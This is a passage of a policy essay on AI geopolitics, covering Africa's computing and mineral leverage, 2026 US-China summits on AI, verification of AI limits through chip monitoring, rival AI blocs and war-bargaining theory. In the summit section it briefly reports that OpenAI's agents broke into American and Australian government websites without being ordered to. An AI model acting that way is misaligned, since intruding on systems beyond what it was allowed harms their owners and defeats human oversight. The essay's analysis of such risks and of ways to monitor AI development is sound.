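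AI models also work less well in African languages. In 2024 OpenAI translated a set of school science questions into five of them. Its model GPT-4o answered 94% correctly in English, 87% in Swahili and 66% in Yoruba, which over 40 million people speak, mostly in Nigeria. The older GPT-3.5 scored 27% in Yoruba, so the gap with English was closing quickly. On a different test in 2025, GPT-5 scored about 81% in Yoruba and about 90% in French.

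Open-weight models lagged further behind. On IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, the best open model of 2024 achieved only 63% of GPT-4o's score. Newer models are probably better, but African governments may still have to choose between open models, which no foreign government can switch off, and closed models that work better in their citizens' languages.

### Congo's cobalt

The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt and has recently tried to use this position. By early 2025, low cobalt prices had sharply reduced the country's tax revenue from the metal. The government banned exports in February and replaced the ban with quotas in October. During 2025 the price of cobalt hydroxide, the form Congo mainly exports, rose 328%, from $5.90 to $25.25 a pound, according to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026). The price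 of the refined metal rose 130%.

Congo's cobalt quotas allow exports of 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027, just under half of what it mined in 2025. At December 2025 prices, that amount would be worth about twice as much as the whole year's production at January prices. In June 2026 Congo also took more control over who could sell by withdrawing miners' unused export rights and giving them to a state-controlled quota, as Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026) reports.

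But prices began to fall that same month. Congo suspended all cobalt exports again from 30 November, indefinitely, according to the Associated Press' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026). Canadian Mining Journal's *Cobalt jumps 33% ahead of Congo export ban* (2026) reports that London futures rose by a third within days of the announcement. Congo can clearly raise the price, but it seems to need a new supply shock to keep it high.

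Buyers of cobalt have alternatives to Congo. Indonesia raised its cobalt output by 29% in 2025 and probably supplied slightly more to the world market that year than Congo did. Carmakers are also using more batteries that contain no cobalt. Congo depends on China to refine its cobalt. China refined 79% of the world's supply in 2025, and a Chinese company, CMOC, was the largest miner in Congo, so an export ban hits Chinese refiners first.

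Cobalt gives Congo little leverage over AI. Electric vehicles and portable electronics account for about three-quarters of demand, and the Cobalt Institute's breakdown has no category for chips or data centres. Some advanced chips contain cobalt, but in layers so thin that a much higher price would hardly affect the cost of a processor. The gas turbines that power data centres also contain some cobalt, but most of the large batteries that store electricity for data centres contain none. Armies need cobalt more, for drone batteries, jet engines and missile parts, but military uses accounted for only 6,800 of the 276,000 tonnes the world used in 2025.

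The other minerals that data centres need mostly give leverage to China. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that by 2030 data centres could need gallium equal to 10% of today's supply, and China refines 95% of the world's gallium. Congo is a major copper producer, but data centres' copper needs in 2030 would equal only about 2% of world demand in 2024, according to The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, which summarises the agency's figures.

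Tantalum is a more useful source of African leverage over AI hardware. The IEA includes it among the minor metals on which high-tech industries depend. Manufacturers use it in capacitors, small components that steady the flow of power on circuit boards, including those in servers. Congo and Rwanda mine more than half of the world's supply. But in 2024 the M23 rebels, whom Rwanda backs, seized Rubaya, Congo's most important tantalum mining area, which leaves the Congolese government with little ability to ration the mineral.

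### People and votes

Africa's population is the youngest in the world, with a median age of about 19, and the UN expects it to reach 2.5 billion by 2050. More than 300 million young Africans will reach working age over the next decade, according to iAfrica's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*. In an economy that needs workers, they could attract factories and give African states much more weight. If AI and robots replaced most labour, this advantage would disappear, and governments would have more unemployed people to support.

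A programme run by the African Development Bank (AfDB) and UNDP aims to use AI to help create up to 40 million jobs by 2035. That would employ about 13% of the 300 million. The target itself is uncertain, since iAfrica found a figure of 25 million elsewhere and no explanation for the difference. Young Africans are also potential customers for AI companies, but their low incomes limit how much a company would concede to reach them.

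African states have more formal weight at the UN, where they hold 54 of the 193 seats in the General Assembly. If every member voted, they would need only 11 allies to block a resolution that requires a two-thirds majority. But they often disagree. When the Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in March 2022, 28 African states voted in favour, 17 abstained, eight were absent and Eritrea voted against.

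UN General Assembly resolutions generally do not bind governments. African votes may matter more in agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards and elects its leaders by one vote per country. A united African bloc could offer to support a candidate in return for funding or training, but it could not force Nvidia to sell chips or the United States to license their export.

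### Joint programmes and Cassava

In its Continental AI Strategy, adopted in July 2024, the African Union asks governments to write national plans, train people, guard against harm and cooperate on data and computing, mostly between 2025 and 2030. The Union can't compel them to do any of this. By early 2026, 15 African countries had national AI strategies and more than 40 had data protection laws, according to Kapitalis.

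In April 2025 leaders meeting in Kigali announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund to support start-ups, internet access and digital infrastructure. Katusiime's *Kigali AI Summit backs $60bn fund* reports that it was meant to create 500,000 jobs a year by 2030. The accompanying declaration had 54 signatories, including the African Union, according to News Ghana's *Africa Launches Historic AI Governance Declaration* (2025). Nine months later the fund's backers had not settled who would pay into it or how it would operate, so it is very unlikely to have paid anything out. African public debt averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, which leaves many governments with little to contribute.

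The AfDB and UNDP followed in February 2026 with their AI 10 Billion Initiative, which they hope will mobilise $1 billion a year for ten years, starting in five countries. That is less than 1% of the $130–170 billion a year that the AfDB thinks African infrastructure needs, and the initiative is meant mostly to coordinate other investors. The East African Community also plans a regional AI fund (iAfrica, *East Africa Moves to Coordinate AI Strategy With Regional Fund*, 2026). In November 2026 the AfDB's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another fund, worth $10 billion (Whitehead, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, 2026).

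The most visible progress has come from a private company, Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. By November 2026 its AI data centre in Cape Town had more than 2,000 processors, and customers had filled its AI capacity sooner than the company expected, according to Bannier's *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*. Many ordinary data centres are half-empty, but this demand suggests that Africans want local AI computing when it is available.

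Cassava's next steps are less certain. It plans to install 12,000 processors in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. The Herald Ghana's *Cassava plans $720m AI infrastructure expansion across five African countries* (2026) notes that the $720 million often quoted for this is a projected need, not money spent. A second South African site, in Johannesburg, has no confirmed opening date. The company wants 40,000 processors across Africa by 2030, fewer than India's subsidised programme already had in June 2026.

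### What outsiders offer

African governments that want more computing power than Cassava can supply have several foreign partners to choose from.

| Partner | Example | What it provides | Terms and risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia's chips and its investment in Cassava | Leading processors and access to American models | American export rules |
| China | Kenya's national data centre at Konza | A loan, construction and Huawei equipment in one package | Debt, and a Chinese contractor |
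| Gulf states | The UAE's $1 billion AI initiative | Finance for AI in health care, farming and other fields | Finance that promotes the UAE's own exports |
| EU | Global Gateway, which aims to mobilise €150 billion in Africa | Loans and guarantees for networks and energy, among other things | European procurement and environmental rules |

The American terms became stricter in November 2026, and the new rule on rented compute also applies to African data centres. Cassava's Cape Town site is big enough to exceed the limit, so Cassava would need an American licence to receive more advanced chips if it rented much of the site to Chinese companies.

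The UAE's initiative was using only a little over 10% of its money in November 2026, a year after its launch, an official said in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The Abu Dhabi Exports Office, which handles the financing, can lend directly to governments that buy from UAE companies. This gives African countries technology they might not otherwise be able to afford, but it also gives the UAE a say in which supplier they use.

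Officials from Italy and the EU took part in the panel that announced the AI 10 Billion Initiative, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank, UNDP and Partners Launch the Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). This gave the initiative some diplomatic support, but African governments cannot infer from it how much European money to expect.

### A new dependence or a better bargain

Egypt's first AI data centre shows why some Africans fear a new dependence. Vodafone Egypt and Cassava launched it to process data inside the country, which helps banks and public bodies comply with local rules. Although the data stay in Egypt, the supply chain "does not become Egyptian", according to iAfrica's *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*. The processors are Nvidia's, and Cassava is headquartered in Britain and backed by an American government lender.

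Nvidia is also a shareholder in Cassava, according to TelecomTV's *Cassava gives its AI factories a local flavour*, so it has more than one kind of influence. Local processors would not protect users from every cut-off. Cassava's platform offers models from Anthropic and Google, and a data centre in Cairo or Cape Town could not have kept Claude Fable 5 running in June.

iAfrica, by contrast, argues that Egypt is harder to pressure because it buys from many companies, including Huawei, Nvidia and Deloitte. Having many suppliers helps only if they can replace one another. If Washington stopped sales of Nvidia chips, ten contractors that used them would all have the same problem. Huawei offers a real alternative if it has chips to spare, but developers would have to adapt their software to those chips.

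Congo provides better evidence that competition raises bargaining power. In 2024 it persuaded the Chinese partners in Sicomines, a copper and cobalt venture, to raise their promised infrastructure spending from $3 billion to $7 billion. In December 2025 it signed a partnership with the United States that promotes investment in mining and infrastructure. A US-backed group is now in talks to buy 40% of Glencore's Congolese mining business, in a deal that would value the business at about $9 billion, according to Investing News Network's *DRC Reinstates Export Ban to Boost Cobalt Prices* (2026).

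However, the partnership gives American investors the first chance to bid on certain mining projects. Congo may therefore have given up some future bargaining power to get the deal, since Chinese companies can't push up the price of those projects until they are allowed to bid.

Most African states also have less to bargain with. Kenya, for example, can offer geothermal power, and in 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a data centre there that would start at 100 megawatts and eventually reach one gigawatt. Kenya's peak electricity demand is only about 2.4 gigawatts, so it would have to expand its power supply enormously to run the full site. Microsoft can find electricity in many other countries, whereas Chinese refiners can't easily replace Congolese cobalt. Competition between outsiders probably helps most African governments get better prices and more control over their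 data, but doesn't end their dependence on foreign chips.

### Signs of a real gain

A larger share of the world's computing capacity would be the simplest sign of progress. If Africa's capacity more than triples and its share remains 0.6%, world capacity would be about 210 gigawatts by then. To hold 2.5% of that, roughly its share of world output, Africa would need over 5 gigawatts, about 14 times what it has today. African hospitals, companies and governments would also have to use that capacity for it to bring much influence.

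Better bargaining by governments would show in their contracts, for example as a binding promise of notice before any cut-off. Congo's export limits can be judged by whether they bring more than temporary price rises. If Chinese or American companies built refineries there to secure their supply, the country would earn more from each tonne and be harder to bypass.

African states would change more by acting together, because suppliers can now play one government off against another. The Africa AI Fund could begin by publishing a list of contributors and payments. A stronger sign of cooperation would be a group of African states jointly buying chips or model access and refusing a bad offer, even when one member could get a better deal alone.

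## Whether agreements and rival blocs can keep the balance

No authority can compel the United States and China to limit their AI, so any limits will have to come from agreements that both want to keep. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings, but they announced very few commitments that either government could verify the other was keeping. Each government has also formed its own AI group with other countries, and officials in Washington have considered telling countries that they can't belong to both.

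### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The leaders also agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability", but Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by it. Beijing promoted a doctrine for relations between the two countries, while Washington promoted deals, with "historic deals" in the headline of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure that the new channels would achieve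 much.

Before Xi's September summit with Trump in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to his Chinese counterpart that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). The leaders agreed to set up a channel for these notifications and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, adds in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

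The incident channel could help if an AI system did something its owners had not ordered. OpenAI's agents have already broken into American and Australian government websites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. If such agents broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might suspect American intelligence, and a quick warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Washington would first have to learn of the break-in from the company, and Beijing would have to believe the explanation. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The two governments still had to settle the details when the leaders met again in November.

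The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It lasted an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days earlier, the United States had issued its rule on rented compute, which two Chinese ministries opposed. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent had hoped the dialogue would let the two countries compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Neither government has announced an agreement on testing.

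### "Super intelligence" and human control

The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. This can be confusing, because the term includes the software that armies have today, which is not superintelligence in the usual sense.

The White House said in September that the United States and China had agreed to use the term "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, and Chinese statements still use "AI".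 The name matters little, but the White House had announced an agreement that Beijing did not confirm.

On 20 November, after Trump's trip to Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Neither government put the agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

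| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Military decisions | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved | Xi said AI must stay under human control; nothing specific to armed forces |
| Rules for AI | Both leaders want "moderate regulations", but the United States opposes global ones | The two countries should coordinate against safety risks |

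Bessent also described the rule in different ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any" military decision and then that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. Under the first version, a ship's automatic gun could not fire at an incoming missile until a sailor approved. Under the second, a general could order an invasion and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how the rule would work.

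Xi and President Joe Biden set a clearer precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published this. That promise covers one rare decision that leaders already keep for themselves. A rule for all major military actions would restrict armies much more, and both armies want AI partly for its speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army hopes to win by deciding faster than its enemies. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the US armed forces are setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand their use of AI and drones. Liao warns that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends.

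Trump and Xi are due to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. American officials had already cut back the agenda and come to see the summit as a backdrop for that meeting, according to Patrick (2026) in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. Trade may take up much of the meeting, because the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 and the two sides have not completed the tariff cuts they discussed in September.

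The progress so far also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could easily drop an unwritten understanding.

### Calls to slow development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right.

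The evaluators are the easiest part, since a company can admit them without waiting for its rivals. Coordinating the pace is harder because a company that slows down alone loses customers, and American companies that agreed among themselves to release fewer products could break competition law. They would at least need their government's permission, and the government would also have to worry about companies in China.

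Trump did not want to negotiate limits on AI. On the morning of the September summit he wrote that he would leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Afterwards he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At the APEC summit he went further, saying that the United States would not allow any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine. He later told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules that would not destroy "trillions of dollars of value", but he has not said what these rules would be.

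The American argument against slowing down is partly about defence. Bessent says that Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Better AI can find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them, so his argument is reasonable for foreign attacks. It is a poor answer to the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, because those came from a leading American laboratory.

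Beijing neither publicly rejected a slowdown nor offered one. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether governments could contain AI. Still, China has reason to be careful about a pause. If both countries froze development today, China would remain about half a year behind with far fewer chips, and American companies would keep selling the better models. In return for a pause, a Chinese leader could reasonably ask for access to chips, which Washington has spent four years restricting. The United States would give up a lead that it could not be sure of recovering if China cheated.

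The calls continued after Shenzhen. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three people who proposed mutual sabotage as a way to deter a race, published an essay warning that people would struggle to control systems a thousand times smarter than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A law of this kind would cover only the United States. To cover both countries, China would have to be persuaded to pass its own, and each country would need to be able to check on the other.

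### Why inspections would reveal too much

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit certain nuclear missiles and to check on each other by satellite. This worked because missile silos are large, stay in one place and look unlike any civilian structure. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is much less suited to this kind of agreement.

How easily a limit on a technology can be verified depends on two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors have to examine the technology closely to find a violation. The second is how far the technology is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. The more places use it, the more unrelated secrets a close examination will expose. Verification is easiest when inspectors can tell weapons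 from other goods at a distance, or when they can look closely without learning much else. AI meets neither condition, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is widely integrated into economies and armed forces.

A model that examines satellite images for a crop insurer could also search for mobile missiles. Both jobs can run on the same chips in the same building, so an inspector cannot tell which is going on by counting buildings. The inspector would have to see the model, its training data and records of what people asked it to do. A Chinese inspector who saw all this in an American data centre could learn how to copy the model, how to attack the network, and perhaps what the US armed forces were looking for, but an inspector who saw less could miss a violation.

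The rule that Bessent announced would be even harder to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Even a person who gives approval may not be in control. An officer who has to approve 600 targets in an hour has six seconds for each, and would probably accept almost everything the software suggested.

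### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of states and firms as an alternative to ordinary arms control. A cartel is a group of suppliers that agree to hold something back because they all gain from keeping it scarce. The leading states and AI companies could agree not to sell or publish their most dangerous systems. Companies would have to take part because they own the models and can see who uses them, which governments often can't.

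Rivals have done something like this before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union joined other exporters in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of nuclear materials and equipment. The two still had thousands of warheads aimed at each other, but they cooperated because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb and each could keep its own arsenal. Vaynman and fellow political scientist Andrew Coe have described the wider effort against nuclear proliferation as collusion between the superpowers.

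A cartel of this kind needs less inspection than a treaty that limits its members' own AI. If a member sells a forbidden system abroad, the others have a good chance of finding it in a customer's hands, but a secret military project leaves no such trace. A cartel also suits two governments that refuse to slow their own AI development but both fear that terrorists will obtain powerful AI.

Cheating would do more damage than in most cartels, however, because a company that publishes a model's weights supplies everyone at once and can't take them back, whereas an oil producer that exceeds its quota adds only a little to the world's supply. Beijing would also have to give up some of the influence it gains from free Chinese models. At best, the cartel would keep the number of dangerous actors small. It would not stop its two main members, the United States and China, from continuing to race or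 using AI against each other.

### Counting chips

Governments may still be able to limit the AI race by monitoring hardware, because training a frontier model takes equipment that is hard to hide. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips and their cooling draw about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can see the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, so inspectors can tell that a site is large without reading its software, but they can't tell from its size what it is training.

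Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a way to find this out with limited access. It has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the model the chip is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, which lets inspectors confirm that the run would have produced those snapshots. Inspectors can repeat short pieces of the training instead of all of it.
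3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large stock outside the system.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a company has 100,000 registered chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000. Using fewer chips would lower the risk of discovery but make the training take longer.

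The third part is the weakest. By Epoch AI's estimates, a tenth of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 could repeat GPT-5's training in about a month if they were in one place and left off the register. China also makes its own chips, so it would have to let foreigners count the chips leaving its factories. Older chips would need new software that their owners could not tamper with.

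Better training methods would also undermine any fixed cap on training computation. A cap set at a tenth of GPT-5's computation would have allowed Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and eventually it would apply to sites too small to notice. A cluster of 750 H100s needs about one megawatt, no more than a large office building uses.

Some of Vaynman and Volpe's objection also remains. Inspectors who repeat part of a training run need the data and code for that part. The two countries could run the checks on computers they both trusted, but they would have to build these first, and each would suspect the other of hiding a backdoor. The scheme also does not check how people use a model after developers have trained it.

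On balance, monitoring could support a cap on the largest training runs for some years, because a violation would take many chips and a government that found one early would have time to respond before the other side gained much. Monitoring could not support a rule about how armies use AI. It is therefore rather odd that the two governments have talked about human control of military decisions, which neither can check, but have shown no public interest in a cap, which they might be able to check.

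### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Both governments have made more progress in recruiting partners. The American-led Pax Silica had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Its members cooperate on the supply of minerals, chips, computing and models. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members. The American group contains more of the countries that make AI hardware. China can use its organization to discuss rules and offer technology to countries that mostly buy it.

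Kazakhstan joined both groups. It borders Russia and China, so it has good reasons not to offend them, and it mines about two-fifths of the world's uranium, which gives it something to offer Washington. Belonging to both groups lets it seek investment from either side. This is more like belonging to two trade associations than to two alliances, because neither group has an army or a mutual defence promise.

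Some American officials disagree. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter against "duplicative" initiatives, addressed to the 35 countries that signed a separate American statement on AI in June. Brookings thinks the letter is aimed mainly at the Chinese organisation, although the draft never names China. If the department sent it, Kazakhstan would have to leave one group or stay in both and test whether Washington was serious.

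Most countries have joined neither Pax Silica nor the Chinese organisation. Even counting every EU member separately, the two groups covered at most 78 of the 193 UN member states, based on Pax Silica's signatories in September and the Chinese organisation's founders. The rest can still meet the United States and China at the UN, where the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarise the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Dialogue's first meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

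Neither UN body can bind a government, and American officials have told the UN that they reject any central control of AI. The panel could still help the two rivals recognize shared dangers, which in Root's model they must face before they cooperate. Beijing may find an assessment by scientists from many countries easier to believe than a warning from Washington. Such assessments have limits, though, as emissions have kept rising even though the UN climate panel's reports have given governments an agreed set of facts since 1990.

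### Clear sides or forced choices

Clear alliances can prevent wars that start from misjudgment. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, gave a speech describing the area in the Pacific that the United States would defend, and he left out South Korea. North Korea invaded five months later. Historians disagree about how much the speech mattered, but after West Germany joined NATO in 1955, nobody could have doubted that the United States was committed to defending it.

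The AI groups don't provide this kind of clarity. Pax Silica does not oblige the United States to defend its members, or even to keep supplying them. India had been a member for almost four months when the American order of June 2026 cut off Indian companies, along with everyone else's, from Claude Fable 5. A Chinese government deciding how far it could push India would learn little from the list of signatories.

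Forcing countries to choose between the United States and China could do harm. A country that has to give up one side's technology loses the option of switching suppliers. Each choice would also look like a gain for one superpower and a loss for the other, so both would compete harder for countries such as Kazakhstan. If China lost most of its foreign customers and suppliers, it would have less to lose by breaking with the United States altogether.

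A better argument for exclusive membership is that a country in both groups might pass restricted chips or designs from one to the other. But the United States already deals with this risk through export licences, which it can refuse to any country, regardless of the groups that country has joined. The November rule on rented compute covers the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia because of what their data centres do. Licensing particular shipments protects the technology without making a government choose between the groups.

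Overlapping blocs seem more likely to steady the balance than mutually exclusive ones. Pax Silica could help verify agreements, because its members make the lithography machines and much of the memory that advanced chips require, and together they could keep a register of where the chips go. China would have little reason to accept a register run by US partners unless it could inspect the records too. It would also have to let others count the chips made in its own factories, and neither Beijing nor Washington has proposed such an exchange.

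## What could break the equilibrium

A government that expected to be at a rival's mercy within a few years could rationally choose war, even if both sides wanted peace and understood each other's strength. A register of chips or an exchange of warnings would do little to prevent this. The balance could also fail if leaders misjudged a rival's AI, the United States and China fought over Taiwan, or an AI system did something nobody had ordered. Conflict between a leading state's government and its AI companies or citizens would probably weaken the balance more slowly.

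### Why a rising state may be unable to buy peace

War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be some way to divide the stakes that leaves both sides better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on such a division. One reason is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength.

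Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. The declining state has a 0.6 probability of winning a war today, but only a 0.1 probability tomorrow. Whoever wins a war today keeps both prizes. If there is no war, the rising state proposes how to divide each prize.

| Declining state's payoff | If war costs it 0.05 | If war costs it 2 |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 0.6 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.15 | 0.6 × 2 − 2 = −0.8 |
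| Best possible offer today | 1 | 1 |
| Offer it can expect tomorrow | 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 0 |
| Peace, at most | 1.05 | 1 |
| Result | War | Peace |

When war does little damage, the rising state can't prevent it even by giving up the whole of today's prize, because tomorrow it will offer only 0.05, which is all the declining state could then gain by fighting. If the rising state also loses 0.05 in a war, it expects 0.4 × 2 − 0.05 = 0.75 from fighting, so both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 1.2 in total and the rising state 0.8. But even after giving up all of today's prize, the rising state would have to hand over another 0.2 tomorrow to honour that deal, when 0.05 would be enough to keep the peace.

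Neither state has misunderstood the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. Chinese leaders, for example, might think an American attack very unlikely and still dread negotiating over trade or Taiwan with a United States that had far better AI.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. The paper also describes a different cause of war, which could apply to a long arms race. A state that must keep spending heavily to deter a rival may decide that one attempt to remove the threat by force would cost less.

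In the second column of the table, power shifts just as far, but the losses from war equal the value of both prizes together. Two states that can retaliate with nuclear weapons are in roughly this position. Sabotage or a blockade would bring much smaller losses, unless it escalated. In the example, the best peace offer succeeds once the expected loss from attacking exceeds 0.2. If a limited attack brings a loss of 0.05 and has an 8% chance of growing into a war that brings a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.21, which is barely enough to deter the attack.

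Analysts disagree about how likely such an attack is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's causes, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

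The second finding fits the model. A country that alone has AGI is the declining state if its rival is about to catch up. It may also expect to lose little in a war because its weapons are better. If the United States reaches AGI first, the greatest danger of a preventive attack could therefore come from Washington, just before China catches up.

### What would reassure a declining state

Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. Suppose the rising state in the example shares enough technology to raise the declining state's chance of winning tomorrow from 0.1 to 0.3. The declining state can then count on 0.25 tomorrow, so peace is worth up to 1.25 to it, while war is worth only 1.15. Similarly, European states that gained land in the past sometimes let their rivals make matching gains.

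American chip controls do the opposite of sharing technology, since they hold back the country that is behind. Washington would object that China might use shared technology to overtake it, which would make the United States the declining state. Sharing therefore has to be limited enough that China does not overtake the United States.

The United States could also try to show that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how it could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival. Breaking a public promise would be embarrassing, but embarrassment would be a weak deterrent if AI made the country overwhelmingly powerful. Leaders and their aims can also change. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy a rival,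 though some of their ideas depend on technology that does not yet exist.

Doubt about the future makes the task easier. The declining state in the example was certain that its chances would collapse. If it thinks they might stay at 0.6, which would still get it 0.55 tomorrow, it will reject the best peace offer only if it is more than 80% sure of the collapse.

Patell and Guest write that a rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain that advantage, and that it would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If Chinese leaders thought the first was 70% likely, and each of the others 70% likely given the ones before it, they would see about a 34% chance of all three. American restraint would then need to reassure them only a little. They might also expect any advantage to be temporary.

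### Misjudging a rival's AI

In RAND's collection on the AGI race, Karl Mueller argues that the actual rate of progress matters less for deterrence than what leaders believe about it. A country still years from AGI could provoke an attack if its rival thought it was close.

Leaders have misjudged military strength that was easier to observe than AI capabilities. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. According to Fearon, Japan had better intelligence and a good plan of attack, but revealing the plan to Russia could have spoiled it. A state with a powerful cyber weapon has the same problem, because a rival that learns how the weapon works can fix the vulnerability it exploits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a state might enter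 a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

Sarah Kreps bases her case for a shorter, more open race on the "security dilemma". In this dilemma, a state arms for its own safety, and others arm in response because they cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through repeated crises, including over Berlin and Cuba. AI is even harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is in private data, code and computing clusters.

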